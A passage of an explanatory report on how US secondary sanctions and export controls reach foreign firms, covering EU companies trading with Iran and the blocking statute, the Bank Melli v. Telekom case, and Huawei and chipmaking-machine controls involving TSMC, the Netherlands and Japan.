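In June 2010 Congress passed the Comprehensive Iran Sanctions, Accountability, and Divestment Act, which threatened the banks of companies that traded with Iran. It worked much better than the Cuba laws of 1996, which had threatened companies directly, because a company with no American customers still needs a bank, and almost every large bank needs dollars.

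### From a correspondent account to an unpaid invoice

Most foreign banks reach the American payment system through a correspondent account, which they hold at a bank in the United States and use for their customers' dollar payments. Under the 2010 law, the Treasury can order American banks to close or restrict that account if the foreign bank knowingly handles a "significant" transaction for Iran's Revolutionary Guards, or for an Iranian bank that Washington has blacklisted over terrorism or weapons. The transaction can be in euros and have nothing to do with the United States.

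Suppose a German company sells €300,000 worth of pumps to a water utility in Isfahan. European law allows the sale, but the utility uses a blacklisted bank, though it is not blacklisted itself.

1. The utility tells its bank to send €300,000 to the pump maker's account in Germany.
2. The German bank sees the name of the Iranian bank on the payment. It can't be sure that the Treasury would regard €300,000 as insignificant.
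3. If the Treasury objected, it could order American banks to close the German bank's correspondent accounts.
4. The German bank could then no longer make dollar payments for any of its customers, including importers who have never sold anything to Iran.
5. The German bank therefore refuses the €300,000. The pump maker has shipped goods it was allowed to sell and does not get paid.

Only the American bank would receive an order from Washington, which makes the measure fairly easy to defend in law.

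The US seldom had to cut off foreign banks for dealing with Iran. In July 2012 the Treasury cut off two, Elaf Islamic Bank in Iraq and China's Bank of Kunlun, which it accused of moving hundreds of millions of dollars for blacklisted Iranian banks. Elaf reduced its Iranian business and regained access the next year. Kunlun, which belonged to China's state oil company, went on handling Iranian payments for years. It had already lost its dollar accounts, so the US could no longer threaten to close them.

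At the end of 2011 Congress extended the threat to banks that dealt with Iran's central bank, which collected the money for Iran's oil. A country could protect its banks by buying significantly less of that oil.

European governments mostly agreed with Washington in these years. The European Union banned imports of Iranian oil from July 2012. In March of that year it also told SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative owned by banks, to disconnect Iranian banks that were under European sanctions. SWIFT carries the messages in which one bank tells another whom to pay, but doesn't hold or move the money itself. A bank without it has to make slower and less secure arrangements with each partner. SWIFT cut off about 30 Iranian banks because European law required it.

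### What BNP Paribas did wrong

In June 2014 BNP Paribas, France's largest bank, pleaded guilty in the United States to breaking American sanctions and agreed to pay $8.97 billion. According to the Justice Department, between 2004 and 2012 it had moved about $6.4 billion through the American financial system for sanctioned Sudanese clients, $1.7 billion for Cuban ones and $650 million for Iranian ones. Staff had removed clients' names from payment messages so that banks in New York would not stop the money. The penalty was slightly more than the total value of the payments, and must have been many times the bank's profit on them. New York's banking regulator also required 13 employees to leave and barred BNP for a year from clearing dollars for parts of its oil and gas business.

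All the conduct in the guilty plea fell under what American lawyers call primary sanctions, because the dollars passed through the United States, partly through BNP's own New York branch. The case involved neither euros nor the 2010 law on correspondent accounts. A French bank that openly accepted euros from an Iranian buyer would have been doing something very different from what BNP admitted.

Other banks seem to have drawn a much broader lesson. In January 2016 the United States suspended most of its secondary sanctions under the 2015 nuclear agreement, in which Iran accepted international inspections and limits on its nuclear programme. The large European banks stayed away from Iran anyway. In May 2016 the US Secretary of State, John Kerry, met European bankers in London to assure them that legitimate business was allowed. HSBC's chief legal officer, Stuart Levey, replied in the Wall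 Street Journal that the bank did not intend to do any new business involving Iran. Levey had earlier led the Treasury's campaign to persuade the world's banks to leave Iran.

It is hard to say how much of this caution came from the BNP case, since HSBC and several other banks had also paid large penalties. But any bank's board could remember BNP's $8.97 billion penalty more easily than the difference between a dollar payment and a euro payment, which its lawyers had to explain.

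### August 2018

On 8 May 2018 President Trump announced that the United States was leaving the nuclear agreement. Foreign companies had 90 or 180 days, depending on the industry, to wind up their business with Iran. The European Union wanted to keep the agreement, which depended on Iran gaining some economic benefit, so it revived the blocking statute of 1996. Since 7 August 2018 the statute's annex has listed five American laws and regulations on Iran, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2021).

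The first American sanctions returned on the same day. Daimler chose that day to say that it had stopped its activities in Iran.

Total had more to lose. In 2017 it had signed a contract to develop part of South Pars, the gas field where it had invested 20 years earlier and received a waiver from President Clinton. It asked for another waiver, with the support of the French government and the European Union, but Washington refused. Total explained in May 2018 that American banks took part in more than 90% of its financing, Americans held over 30% of its shares, and it had more than $10 billion of capital in the United States. It had spent less than €40 million on the Iranian project, and by August it had withdrawn.

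Peugeot's parent company, PSA, began suspending its Iranian joint ventures in June 2018, even though it sold no cars in the United States. It had sold about 445,000 cars in Iran in 2017, though Iran accounted for under 1% of its revenue. PSA still depended on banks that would have been badly hurt by losing access to dollars.

Air France and British Airways announced in late August that they would stop flying to Tehran. Both gave commercial reasons, which may well have been true. The sanctions had driven away business travellers, so an airline could leave Iran because of American policy without deciding to comply with it. The statute's ban on compliance hardly applies to such a decision.

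SWIFT was in a harder position, since the statute plainly applied to it. In November 2018 it again began suspending Iranian banks, including the central bank, although European policy was to keep them connected. European law had required its earlier suspensions, in 2012. An American law of 2012 lets the president sanction anyone who knowingly provides specialised financial messaging to Iran's central bank, according to *Opinion of Advocate General Hogan* (Hogan, 2021), written for a later case at the EU's Court of Justice. The EU had added that law to the statute's annex in August 2018. SWIFT called its decision regrettable and said it was protecting the stability and integrity of the global financial system, and no European authority fined it.

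Trade collapsed. Eurostat, the Union's statistical office, recorded roughly these figures for goods, in billions of euros:

| Year | Exports to Iran | Imports from Iran | Policy at the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2013 | 5.4 | 0.8 | Europe and the United States both had sanctions |
| 2017 | 10.8 | 10.1 | Both had suspended most of them |
| 2019 | 4.5 | 0.7 | Only the United States had restored them |

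EU trade with Iran fell by about three quarters between 2017 and 2019. The comparison with 2013 reflects worse on the blocking statute, because European companies traded slightly less with Iran in 2019, when the Union was encouraging trade, than in 2013, when the Union itself banned Iranian oil.

Some of that fall happened because Iran's currency had lost much of its value and Iranians could afford fewer imports, not because European companies were complying with sanctions. But oil made up most of the fall in Europe's imports from Iran, and there the evidence of overcompliance is strong. Washington exempted Italy and Greece in November 2018, allowing them to keep buying Iranian oil for six months, but neither country's refiners bought any.

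### INSTEX

In January 2019, France, Germany and Britain set up a company in Paris called INSTEX (Instrument in Support of Trade Exchanges). It was meant to solve the payment problem by letting European companies trade with Iran without moving money between Europe and Iran.

Suppose a German company sells €500,000 of medicine to an Iranian hospital supplier, and a French company buys €500,000 of pistachios from an Iranian grower. Normally one payment would go from Iran to Germany and another from France to Iran, and a bank might block either. INSTEX would instead arrange for the French importer to pay the German exporter. A sister company in Tehran would arrange for the hospital supplier to pay the pistachio grower in rials, so no money would cross the Iranian border.

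The governments owned INSTEX themselves, partly to protect it. To punish it, Washington would have had to sanction a company owned by its closest allies. Belgium, Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and later Spain also became shareholders, bringing the total to ten.

INSTEX completed only one transaction, an export of medical goods from Germany in March 2020, reportedly worth about €500,000. In March 2023 its owners decided to close it and said Iran had blocked every other deal for political reasons. Iranian officials had complained for years that the Europeans were offering a channel for medicine when Iran needed to sell oil.

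Both accounts have some merit, but the trade imbalance between the Union and Iran also limited INSTEX, which could match an export only with an import of similar value. In 2019 the Union sold Iran goods worth about €4.5 billion and bought goods worth €0.7 billion, so even a perfect system could have matched less than a sixth of European exports. Importing Iranian oil would have closed the gap. Without those imports, someone had to put money or credit into the system, and the European governments never put in enough to matter.

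State ownership also protected only INSTEX. The German medicine company and its bank were still private, and Washington could punish them for the sale itself if it went beyond the food and medicine that American law exempted. That is probably why INSTEX started with trade that the United States already allowed.

### A telephone contract in Hamburg

Iran's state-owned Bank Melli had a branch in Hamburg and bought its telephone and internet connections from Telekom Deutschland. It paid about €2,000 a month, always on time. On 5 November 2018 the United States put the bank back on its blacklist. On 16 November Telekom cancelled all the bank's contracts with immediate effect, and sent the same cancellation letter to at least four other customers in Germany with links to Iran. Lieberknecht recounts that the American ambassador, Richard Grenell, thanked the company on Twitter with the hashtag "#sanctionsareworking".

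A Hamburg court ordered Telekom to keep the lines open until the normal notice periods ran out. Telekom then gave ordinary notice without stating a reason, which German law allows for open-ended contracts. Bank Melli argued that the real reason was the American sanctions, and that the blocking statute made the notice void. The appeal court in Hamburg sent the question to the EU's Court of Justice.

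The rule for when it pays to obey explains why Telekom acted as it did. Bank Melli brought in €24,000 a year in revenue. The Telekom group's turnover in 2018 was about €76 billion, about half of it from the United States. Germany could fine a company up to €500,000 for breaking the blocking statute.

Washington was unlikely to destroy a €38 billion business over Bank Melli's telephone lines, so this estimate assumes that Telekom could have lost at most 1% of that business, or €380 million. If a German fine had been certain, keeping Bank Melli as a customer would have saved Telekom €524,000. Obeying Washington would still have been the better choice if the chance of US punishment was above about one in 725. If Telekom expected no German fine, which was realistic, a one in 16,000 chance of US punishment would have been enough to justify obeying.

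The company also had a particular reason to avoid a dispute with the American government that year: its American subsidiary needed government approval to merge with a competitor, Sprint. Lieberknecht thinks it was clearly the wrong time to annoy American authorities over a commercially insignificant contract.

The direct American fine was a much smaller danger. According to Hogan, the civil penalty for each violation was the larger of $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, an amount of the same order as the German fine. Hogan also remarks that nobody in the case had specified which American provision Telekom would have broken by keeping Bank Melli as a customer, so Telekom may have dropped the bank to comply with a rule that did not cover telephone lines.

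#### The Advocate General's complaint

The Advocate General in the case, Gerard Hogan, strongly criticised the statute in his opinion of May 2021. An Advocate General is a member of the court who gives an independent opinion before the judges decide. Hogan thought the statute placed European companies in "impossible – and quite unfair – dilemmas", and he suggested that EU legislators review how it worked.

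It was unclear whether Bank Melli could use the statute at all. The statute is meant to protect European companies from American law, but an Iranian state bank was using it to force a European company to keep it as a customer. Hogan took this objection seriously but concluded that the bank could sue, because otherwise enforcement would be left to the member states. If some of them were reluctant to act, a large company could quietly obey Washington, others would follow, and the statute would no longer deter companies from doing so.

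Hogan would also have required Telekom to justify its decision from the start. A company can have ethical reasons for refusing to deal with Iran, and freedom of conscience protects them. But Hogan wanted evidence that those reasons were sincere, such as a consistent policy of refusing all business linked to the Iranian government. Otherwise, any company could claim ethical objections as soon as American sanctions took effect.

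#### What the court decided

The Court of Justice agreed with Hogan in its ruling of 21 December 2021 that the ban applies even if no American authority has contacted the company. The threat of a penalty is enough for the American laws to influence companies, so a ban that applied only after an order would miss most of their effect.

The judges were more lenient than Hogan about reasons, ruling that a company may end a contract with a blacklisted customer without giving any. But if the customer sues and all the available evidence suggests at first sight that the company was obeying the American law, the company must prove that it was not. The court changed the usual burden of proof because evidence of a company's motives is normally in its own files, which the customer can't access.

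Telekom sent its first letter eleven days after the sanctions, and that timing looked suspicious, as did its letters to the other customers. The rule is probably less useful against a company with better legal advice, which could wait six months and cancel some unrelated contracts at the same time. A customer would then find it much harder to show grounds for suspicion.

Under German law, a termination that breaks a legal ban is void. Finally, the court accepted that result in principle but said that it must not be disproportionate. A national court has to weigh the aims of the statute against the likelihood and size of the company's losses in the United States. It should also consider whether the company asked the Commission for permission to comply with the US sanctions, which Telekom apparently had not done.

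The case then went back to Hamburg, where the appeal court found in October 2022 that Telekom's intention to obey the American sanctions was decisive, whether or not they covered its contract. The court allowed no further appeal. Critics in German law journals objected that it was penalising a state of mind. They argued that if no American law required Telekom to drop the bank, the company had nothing to comply with. That is a reasonable reading of "comply", but it would exempt overcompliance, which causes much of the damage.

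#### A court order as an excuse

A fine makes it more expensive to comply with US sanctions, but a company can choose to pay it and still end the contract. If a court annuls the termination, the company is still bound by the contract.

It also has a document to show the Americans. In 1965 Fruehauf's American owners could tell the US government that a French court had overruled them. American courts have a similar defence for people whom a foreign government has compelled to act, but they apply it narrowly. Hogan describes *United States v. Brodie* (2001), in which defendants who had traded with Cuba relied on the blocking laws of Canada, Britain and the European Union. The court in Pennsylvania rejected the defence. It thought the doctrine had no place in a criminal case, and noted that none of those laws had obliged the defendants to sell anything to Cuba.

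A judgment ordering one company to serve one customer comes much closer to that kind of compulsion. It might not persuade an American prosecutor, but a company that wants to keep its Iranian customer may still be better off losing a lawsuit in Hamburg than citing the statute on its own initiative.

### Who used the statute

Between August 2018 and March 2021, the European Commission received 63 notifications of harm from the listed American laws, or about two a month. Of these, 35 concerned Cuba and 28 concerned Iran, and they came from only 12 member states. Annual trade with Iran fell by about €16 billion over the same period.

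Eighteen notifications, most of them related to Iran, concerned problems with financial services, such as a bank blocking the payment for an export or closing a customer's account. Another 15 described business partners that had pulled out, including airlines, software suppliers and delivery companies. One postal company told a customer that it could not deliver a parcel to Cuba because of the American embargo.

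The European Commission believed that many more companies were affected than had reported it. A company that has given in to American pressure has a reason to keep quiet, since a full report could amount to admitting that it broke the statute. Others may not have known they had to report. In the Commission's *Summary of Results of the Open Public Consultation* (2021), respondents complained that companies and even national courts knew too little about the statute.

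The Commission's 2021 report gives no total for the authorisations it has granted to obey an American law. It mentions one, granted in April 2020 to Clearstream, a German company that holds securities for banks and investors. Clearstream had frozen the securities of an Iranian-owned investor, which challenged the authorisation in the EU's courts.

The report also gives no figure for penalties, and by 2025 German authorities had fined nobody for breaking the ban. Officials have little reason to impose fines, because they would be punishing a domestic company, often a large employer, for protecting itself against a foreign government that they could not restrain.

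### Did it fail?

The statute did not keep European companies in Iran. Total, PSA and Daimler left, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks, and trade fell to its level during Europe's own embargo. It's hard to find a large company that stayed because of the statute.

The blocking statute had too little bargaining value on its own to notice. Its defenders can argue that it was never only a commercial measure, and that even a law most companies ignore might help in negotiations by showing Washington that its sanctions have a political cost. In 1998 the earlier version formed part of the pressure that led Clinton to waive sanctions on Total. But Europe had also brought, and then suspended, a case at the World Trade Organization, and Clinton wanted a settlement. In 2018 the Union brought no such case over Iran, and the Trump administration rejected its requests for exemptions.

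The statute may have had more effect in Tehran. Iran kept to the main limits of the nuclear agreement for about a year after the United States withdrew, while the Europeans promised help. But Iran had other reasons to wait, including the hope of a different American president, so this is weak evidence that the statute influenced it. Iran began to exceed the limits in the summer of 2019 and complained that Europe had not delivered.

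The better argument for the statute is that it has changed the outcome of some contract disputes. An Italian court stopped a bank from ending its services to a company with Iranian partners, and another ordered a bank to release a payment from an Iranian buyer. A Dutch court ordered a software company to keep supplying a distributor that served Cuba, after the company had ended the contract because of its new American owner. In Hamburg, a company linked to Iranian shipping failed in its first attempt to keep its bank account, but, according to Tehran Bureau's *German court sides with Iranian shipping company in sanctions dispute*, a court later held that American sanctions alone did not justify the bank's closing it.

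The protection can also reach ordinary people. Tehran Bureau's *German court rebukes bank over U.S. sanctions compliance* describes a German citizen of Iranian descent who had been with the same bank for over 30 years. The US Treasury put the customer on its blacklist in 2020, and the bank closed all the customer's accounts. In June 2025, almost five years after the closures, the appeal court in Frankfurt awarded compensation because the bank had acted so soon after the listing.

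Companies do not always lose these cases. A French court accepted that a bank could end its relationship with an exporter to Iran because of the risk of American sanctions, and faulted it only for giving no notice. Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, ruled partly against each side in the Clearstream dispute (*Urteil XI ZR 59/23*, 2025). It rejected a lower court's view that Clearstream could escape the ban merely because its application to the Commission was still undecided. But it also held that the threat of foreign sanctions can justify a company in withholding a customer's property if defying those sanctions would be an unreasonable burden.

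Under that test, the more a company stands to lose in the United States, the easier it is to argue that European law should not force it to resist. The companies that Washington can most easily pressure therefore have the best excuse for giving in. Small exporters with no American business don't have this excuse, but they were never the main problem.

Most of the winners in these cases were customers whose bank or supplier had dropped them. The statute can make a bank compensate a customer in Europe, but it has been much less effective at making banks accept further payments from Iran.

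### The return of UN sanctions

In August 2025 France, Germany and Britain formally accused Iran of breaking the nuclear agreement. That started a 30-day period in which the UN Security Council could adopt a resolution to keep its old sanctions suspended. The Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Decision (CFSP) 2025/1971* (2025) records that the Security Council adopted none, so six earlier UN resolutions applied again. On 29 September the EU restored its own sanctions through six legal instruments, which Steptoe's *The EU Reimposes Nuclear-Related Sanctions on Iran* describes.

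The Council's decision changed the lists of people and organisations under European sanctions. It did not automatically remove the American laws on Iran from the blocking statute's annex, which the Union has to amend separately, as it did in 2018.

The Iran entries now matter much less, however. A company that refuses to buy Iranian oil is once again obeying European law. A bank whose assets the Union has frozen has little ground to complain that a telephone company cut it off to comply with American sanctions. The entries still matter mainly where American sanctions go further than European ones. The United States penalises foreigners who supply Iran's car industry, for example, while the European measures concentrate on energy, finance, transport and goods with military or nuclear uses. A German company that drops an Iranian carmaker to comply with American sanctions could therefore still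 be breaking the statute.

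## Huawei and chipmaking machines: rules that follow American technology, 2018 to 2024

Almost every advanced chip factory needs American machines and software, just as almost every large bank needs dollars. From 2020 the United States used the factories' dependence to stop those in Taiwan and elsewhere from supplying Huawei, China's largest maker of telecoms equipment. It later used the same dependence in negotiations with the Netherlands and Japan over chipmaking machines.

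ZTE, a smaller Chinese company, had already shown how much damage losing American supplies could do. In April 2018 the Commerce Department cut ZTE off from American exports for breaking a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. Within weeks ZTE announced it had stopped its main operations. President Trump let it resume in July, after it agreed to pay $1 billion and replace its board.

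In May 2019 the department put Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates on the Entity List, so companies needed a licence to send them anything under American export control. The listing also disrupted the bodies that write technical standards, until the department made an exception for them. Huawei coped much better than ZTE. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gives three reasons in its *Summary of the NCSC's analysis of the May 2020 US sanction*: many foreign components fell below the 25% threshold for re-export controls, Huawei had stockpiled others, and its chip design subsidiary, HiSilicon, could design replacements for the American chips it had lost.

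HiSilicon owned no factories for such chips. It sent its most advanced designs to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest contract chipmaker, and the 2019 listing did not stop TSMC from making the chips.

### How the foreign direct product rule works

In 2020 the Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, closed that gap by extending the foreign direct product rule. The rule has several versions for different goods and targets. According to the bureau's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, each version applies American export law to a foreign product only if the product passes two tests.

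The product test depends on how an item was made, and the 25% threshold does not apply to it. An item meets the test if it is the direct product of listed American technology or software, as when engineers draw a circuit layout with American design software. It also meets the test if it comes from a plant that is itself the direct product of American technology, or from a plant with one "major component" of that kind. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. When a company asked what "essential" meant, the Bureau replied that involvement in any stage of production was enough. A factory with hundreds of European and Japanese machines and a single American tester could therefore fall under the rule.

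The other test concerns where the item is going or who will use it. For Huawei, it is an end-user test. An item meets this test if the supplier knows that a listed Huawei company is a party to the deal, or that the item will go into something Huawei makes, buys or orders. For advanced AI chips, it is mainly a destination test. It covers China and some other countries, as well as deliveries anywhere in the world to a company whose parent has its headquarters in China. An AI chip sent from Taiwan to a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia would meet this test.

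An item that meets both tests does not always need a licence, but one for Huawei does, and the Bureau normally refuses to grant it. The Bureau decides case by case only on items useful for networks no more advanced than 4G.

In *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020), the Bureau of Industry and Security responded to suppliers who complained that they could not investigate their customers' whole supply chains. It referred them to its existing definition of knowledge, which includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier that avoids asking obvious questions can still break the rule. The Bureau also rejected an industry association's request to exempt older types of chip, those on the market since 2011 or before.

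That document also tightened the rule. The May 2020 version, printed in the Federal Register (2020), covered only items that Huawei had helped to design, so Huawei could still buy standard processors designed by others. In August the Bureau dropped that condition. The NCSC had warned in July that Washington could easily block standard processors too.

### A phone processor from Shenzhen to Taiwan

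Suppose HiSilicon wants a new processor for a Huawei phone.

1. Its engineers in Shenzhen design the processor with American software.
2. They send the layout to TSMC, which makes the chip on machines from several countries. American machines deposit some of the layers and check the result for defects.
3. The chip passes the product test twice, because of the software and because of the machines.
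4. TSMC knows that Huawei is the customer, so the chip also passes the end-user test.
5. TSMC now needs a licence from Washington to deliver a chip made in Taiwan to a customer in China. It can expect a refusal, so it turns down the order.

TSMC would still need a licence if it made only an unfinished wafer, the disc of silicon that holds many chips, and sold it to a second company knowing that company would complete it for Huawei. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Direct Product Rules* gives almost exactly this example.

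TSMC took no new orders from Huawei after the May rule took effect. The rule allowed TSMC to finish chips already in production and ship them until 14 September, and the company's chairman said it would ship none after that. Huawei had accounted for 14% of TSMC's sales in 2019, or roughly $5 billion, and was its second-largest customer after Apple, according to Caixin's *TSMC Cuts Off Computer Chip Sales to Huawei Under U.S. Sanctions* (2020).

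The rule for when it pays to obey clearly favors obeying in TSMC's case. Suppose that profits are proportional to sales and that defying Washington would have put at risk the 86% of TSMC's sales that went to customers other than Huawei. Obeying would then have been the better choice if the chance of punishment was above about 16%, even if nobody else had wanted the factory capacity that Huawei gave up. Other customers did want it, so TSMC lost less by obeying. The chance of punishment must also have been close to 100%, because anyone can open a Huawei phone and identify the maker of its processor.

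Dresser France could deliver its compressors in 1982 because it already had the American technology it needed. A chip factory, by contrast, constantly needs spare parts, software updates and visits from its suppliers' engineers. Taiwan also relies on the United States for weapons, and its government did not order anyone to deliver, as the French government had.

Companies could still misread the rule. The American disk drive maker Seagate decided that the rule did not cover its drives and sold Huawei about $1.1 billion worth after August 2020, while its two competitors stopped selling to Huawei. In 2023 Seagate agreed to pay a $300 million penalty.

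### Huawei's lost phones and its recovery

Huawei's revenue grew by 19% in 2019, the year of the Entity List decision. Growth slowed to 3.8% in 2020, and Ken Hu, one of the company's rotating chairmen, blamed the weak phone business on a shortage of chips (Barrett, 2021, *Huawei's plan to stockpile chips didn't pay off*). In 2021 revenue fell by 29%, from 891 billion to 637 billion yuan, according to Huawei's annual report. Revenue from consumer products halved, while revenue from telecoms operators fell by only 7% (TechNode, 2022). A phone maker needs very large numbers of the newest chips every year, but network base stations can use older ones, and Huawei could keep building them from its stockpile for longer.

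Part of the fall came from Huawei's sale of its cheaper phone brand, Honor, in November 2020, which removed Honor's sales from its accounts. But Huawei sold the brand because Honor could not get chips either, so the rule probably caused most of the fall, directly or indirectly. The sale also helps explain why Huawei's profit rose by 76% even though its revenue fell.

In August 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with an advanced processor made in China by the Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC). The phone showed that a Chinese factory could use the machines it already had to make better chips than the US government intended. SMIC still relied on foreign machines, including American and Dutch ones, so the phone did not disprove the NCSC's view in 2020 that building chips without American technology would normally take decades.

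Huawei also seems to have got chips from Taiwan indirectly. In October 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights found a processor made by TSMC inside Huawei's latest AI chip. Huawei told Bloomberg that it had produced nothing through TSMC since the 2020 changes. TSMC stopped supplying a customer that it suspected of passing chips on to Huawei (Fortune, 2024). The US government later issued guidance about foreign companies that use Huawei's AI chips.

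By 2025 Huawei's revenue had recovered to 881 billion yuan (Huawei, 2026), about 1% below its 2020 peak before adjusting for inflation. Because of the rule, Huawei lost several years of growth and its position in the phone market abroad. The rule also gave Chinese chipmakers a very large customer that could no longer buy from their best competitor.

### The campaign against Huawei's 5G equipment

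The United States could cut off Huawei's chips without any other government's agreement, but it needed agreement to keep Huawei out of other countries' 5G networks, then the new generation of mobile networks, because each country decides what equipment its operators may use. American officials argued that China could use Huawei's equipment to spy on allies or shut down their networks, which Huawei denied. In February 2019 the Secretary of State, Mike Pompeo, said the United States would not be able to share information with countries that put the equipment in critical systems.

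Some allies did not need persuading. Australia excluded Huawei in August 2018 after a review by its own security agencies, before the United States put Huawei on the Entity List and almost two years before the chip rule.

On 28 January 2020, Britain decided to keep Huawei out of the most sensitive parts of its 5G networks but to allow it up to 35% of the rest. It did so despite American warnings (Business Insider, *The UK says it will remove Huawei from its 5G network*), and there is no public evidence that Washington reduced intelligence sharing in response. On 14 July, two months after the chip rule, Britain reversed its decision. Operators could not buy new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of 2020 and had to remove all Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. Johnston (2020), in *UK 5G network faces three-year delay and £2bn extra cost*, put the cost at up to £2 billion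 and the delay at up to three years.

The British government said it had changed its mind because of the American rule, and the technical case for this explanation is good. Britain had allowed Huawei into its networks on condition that a centre in Banbury, which Huawei owned and the NCSC directed, could check the company's products. The centre belonged to Huawei UK, which was on the Entity List, so the rule could stop Huawei from sending it designs to inspect. Huawei would also have had to rebuild its products around unfamiliar chips, and the NCSC already had a low opinion of its software engineering. The UK government's *DRAFT Designated Vendor Direction under section 105Z1 of the Communications Act 2003*, addressed to British telephone companies, included a ban on most Huawei equipment whose supply chain had changed because of the rule.

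Meyer (2020), in *The U.K. is finally banning Huawei's 5G equipment*, thought instead that Britain had given in to Washington and to Conservative members of parliament. In March, 38 Conservatives had voted against their own government over Huawei. Political pressure probably explains some of the decision, because the ban also covered equipment installed before the chip rule, while the NCSC was mainly worried about products made after it. But ministers were more lenient on fixed broadband, where operators had few other suppliers, which suggests they were weighing practical risks. Britain probably changed course when it did because of the chip rule, and politics may have made the ban stricter.

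In Germany, neither the threat nor the chip rule was enough on its own. In March 2019 the American ambassador, Richard Grenell, wrote to the economics minister that Washington might share less intelligence if Germany used Huawei in its 5G network. Germany did not exclude the company. A 2021 law let the government ban components from suppliers it did not trust, but the government reached a decision only in July 2024. Operators then agreed to remove Huawei and ZTE from the core of their 5G networks by the end of 2026 and, by the end of 2029, to replace the Chinese software that manages the rest, though they could keep the antennas. By then Germany had lost its supply of Russian gas and was reviewing its dependence on China, so the 2019 letter and the 2020 chip rule probably explain little of the result.

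Hungary, a member of NATO and the European Union, declined altogether and announced in 2019 that Huawei would help build its 5G network. South Korea told American officials that the choice belonged to private companies, and one of its three mobile operators, LG Uplus, kept its Huawei equipment. The United States still kept more than 28,000 troops in the country. Sharing less intelligence with an ally also hurts the country that cuts back, and governments could see that Washington was reluctant to carry out its threat to do so.

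### Machines from the Netherlands and Japan

Controls on chipmaking machines also depended on other governments, but here Washington had more useful leverage than threats over intelligence sharing. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* puts the American share of the industry's value added at 41%, and the European and Japanese shares at 24% each. If the United States acted alone, Chinese factories could buy many of the same machines from its allies. The Dutch company ASML matters most, because it alone makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Its older deep ultraviolet machines can also make advanced chips, though less efficiently.

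| Date | Government | Measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | Netherlands | Does not renew ASML's licence to send an extreme ultraviolet machine to China |
| October 2022 | United States | Restricts its own machines, and the work of Americans at advanced Chinese factories |
| July 2023 | Japan | Requires licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment |
| September 2023 | Netherlands | Requires licences for ASML's newer deep ultraviolet machines |
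| October 2023 | United States | Claims control over two older ASML models bound for advanced Chinese factories |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | Takes over the licensing of those two models |
| December 2024 | United States | Extends the foreign direct product rule to machines, with exemptions |

In January 2023 the American, Dutch and Japanese governments met in Washington and reached an agreement they never published. The Dutch and Japanese controls followed later that year. The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, had said before the meeting that the Netherlands would not simply copy the American rules. Neither country named China in its measures or copied the American ban on citizens working at advanced Chinese factories. Japan requires licences for exports to most of the world but has a simpler procedure for 42 friendly countries and regions.

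In December 2024 Washington introduced a product test that could bring a listed machine under American law merely because it contained a chip made with American tools, as practically every modern machine does. The Bureau exempted machines exported from 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, on the basis that those countries had equivalent controls of their own. South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore were not exempt.

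Suppose a Dutch company wants to sell a €50 million machine to a Chinese factory. If the Netherlands has its own export control on the machine, the company applies for a licence in The Hague, where officials know the company and have to answer to the Dutch parliament if they refuse. Otherwise, it applies in Washington. The Dutch government can keep its licensing authority by aligning its rules with the American ones, but it can no longer let the company sell without a licence.

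Something similar had already happened with the two older ASML models. In October 2023 Washington stopped applying the usual threshold for American content to them, unless the exporting country had put them on its own control list. The Dutch did so 11 months later, and ASML began applying to its own government for licences instead of to Washington, though in principle this made the machines no easier to sell.

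The US government can withdraw the exemption whenever it chooses. Members of Congress have since proposed the MATCH Act, which would push allies to bring their controls on chipmaking machines closer to American ones and would widen American authority over foreign machines that rely on US technology.

### Whether the allies had a choice

The main evidence that Washington compelled the Dutch is that they had granted the licence for the extreme ultraviolet machine in 2018, before it intervened. Reuters reported in 2020 that American officials found the machine had too little American content for them to block the sale themselves, then lobbied the Dutch for months and showed Prime Minister Mark Rutte classified intelligence. In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that Washington was considering using the foreign direct product rule against ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron if their governments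 did not tighten controls. Two months later the Dutch took over the licensing of ASML's older models.

But the Dutch and Japanese governments also had their own reasons to restrict exports. Dutch intelligence services had warned for years about Chinese theft of technology, and ASML disclosed in February 2023 that a former employee in China had taken confidential data. Japan had passed an economic security law in 2022. If Washington relied on persuasion in 2019 because it lacked the legal power to block the machine's export, the Dutch could have refused, and "compelled" is too strong a word for that occasion.

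Park (2026) writes in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* that the United States "persuaded" Japan, and that some politicians and business leaders in Tokyo feared Chinese retaliation and losses for companies with many Chinese customers. Park mainly argues that allies can share an aim and still disagree about who pays for it, so Washington should offset some of their costs.

These costs took time to appear. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023 and 41% in 2024, as Chinese factories bought machines that were still legal, some hurrying to buy before the rules tightened. Tokyo Electron also made more than 40% of its sales in China for a time. American companies had faced strict controls since October 2022 and complained that their foreign competitors faced no such controls, so they had a commercial interest in allied controls. South Korea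 was in a worse position, because its memory chip makers, Samsung and SK Hynix, needed American licences to send China the advanced memory used with AI chips.

The allies' 2023 controls look like the result of pressure on governments that already partly agreed. They came nine months or more after the American controls and were narrower, which suggests that the allies had room to bargain. The later Dutch decisions are weaker evidence of the allies' preferences, because even a government that wanted no controls would rather license its own machines than leave that to Washington.

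Licensing decisions would be better evidence. If Dutch officials regularly approved sales that American officials would have refused, that would suggest the Dutch had aligned mainly to keep their authority. If they refused sales that the United States would have allowed, or kept their controls after the United States relaxed its own, that would suggest they shared the aim. Outsiders can't easily check, because governments rarely publish decisions about individual customers.

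## Russia: penalties on foreign banks and oil buyers, 2022 to 2026

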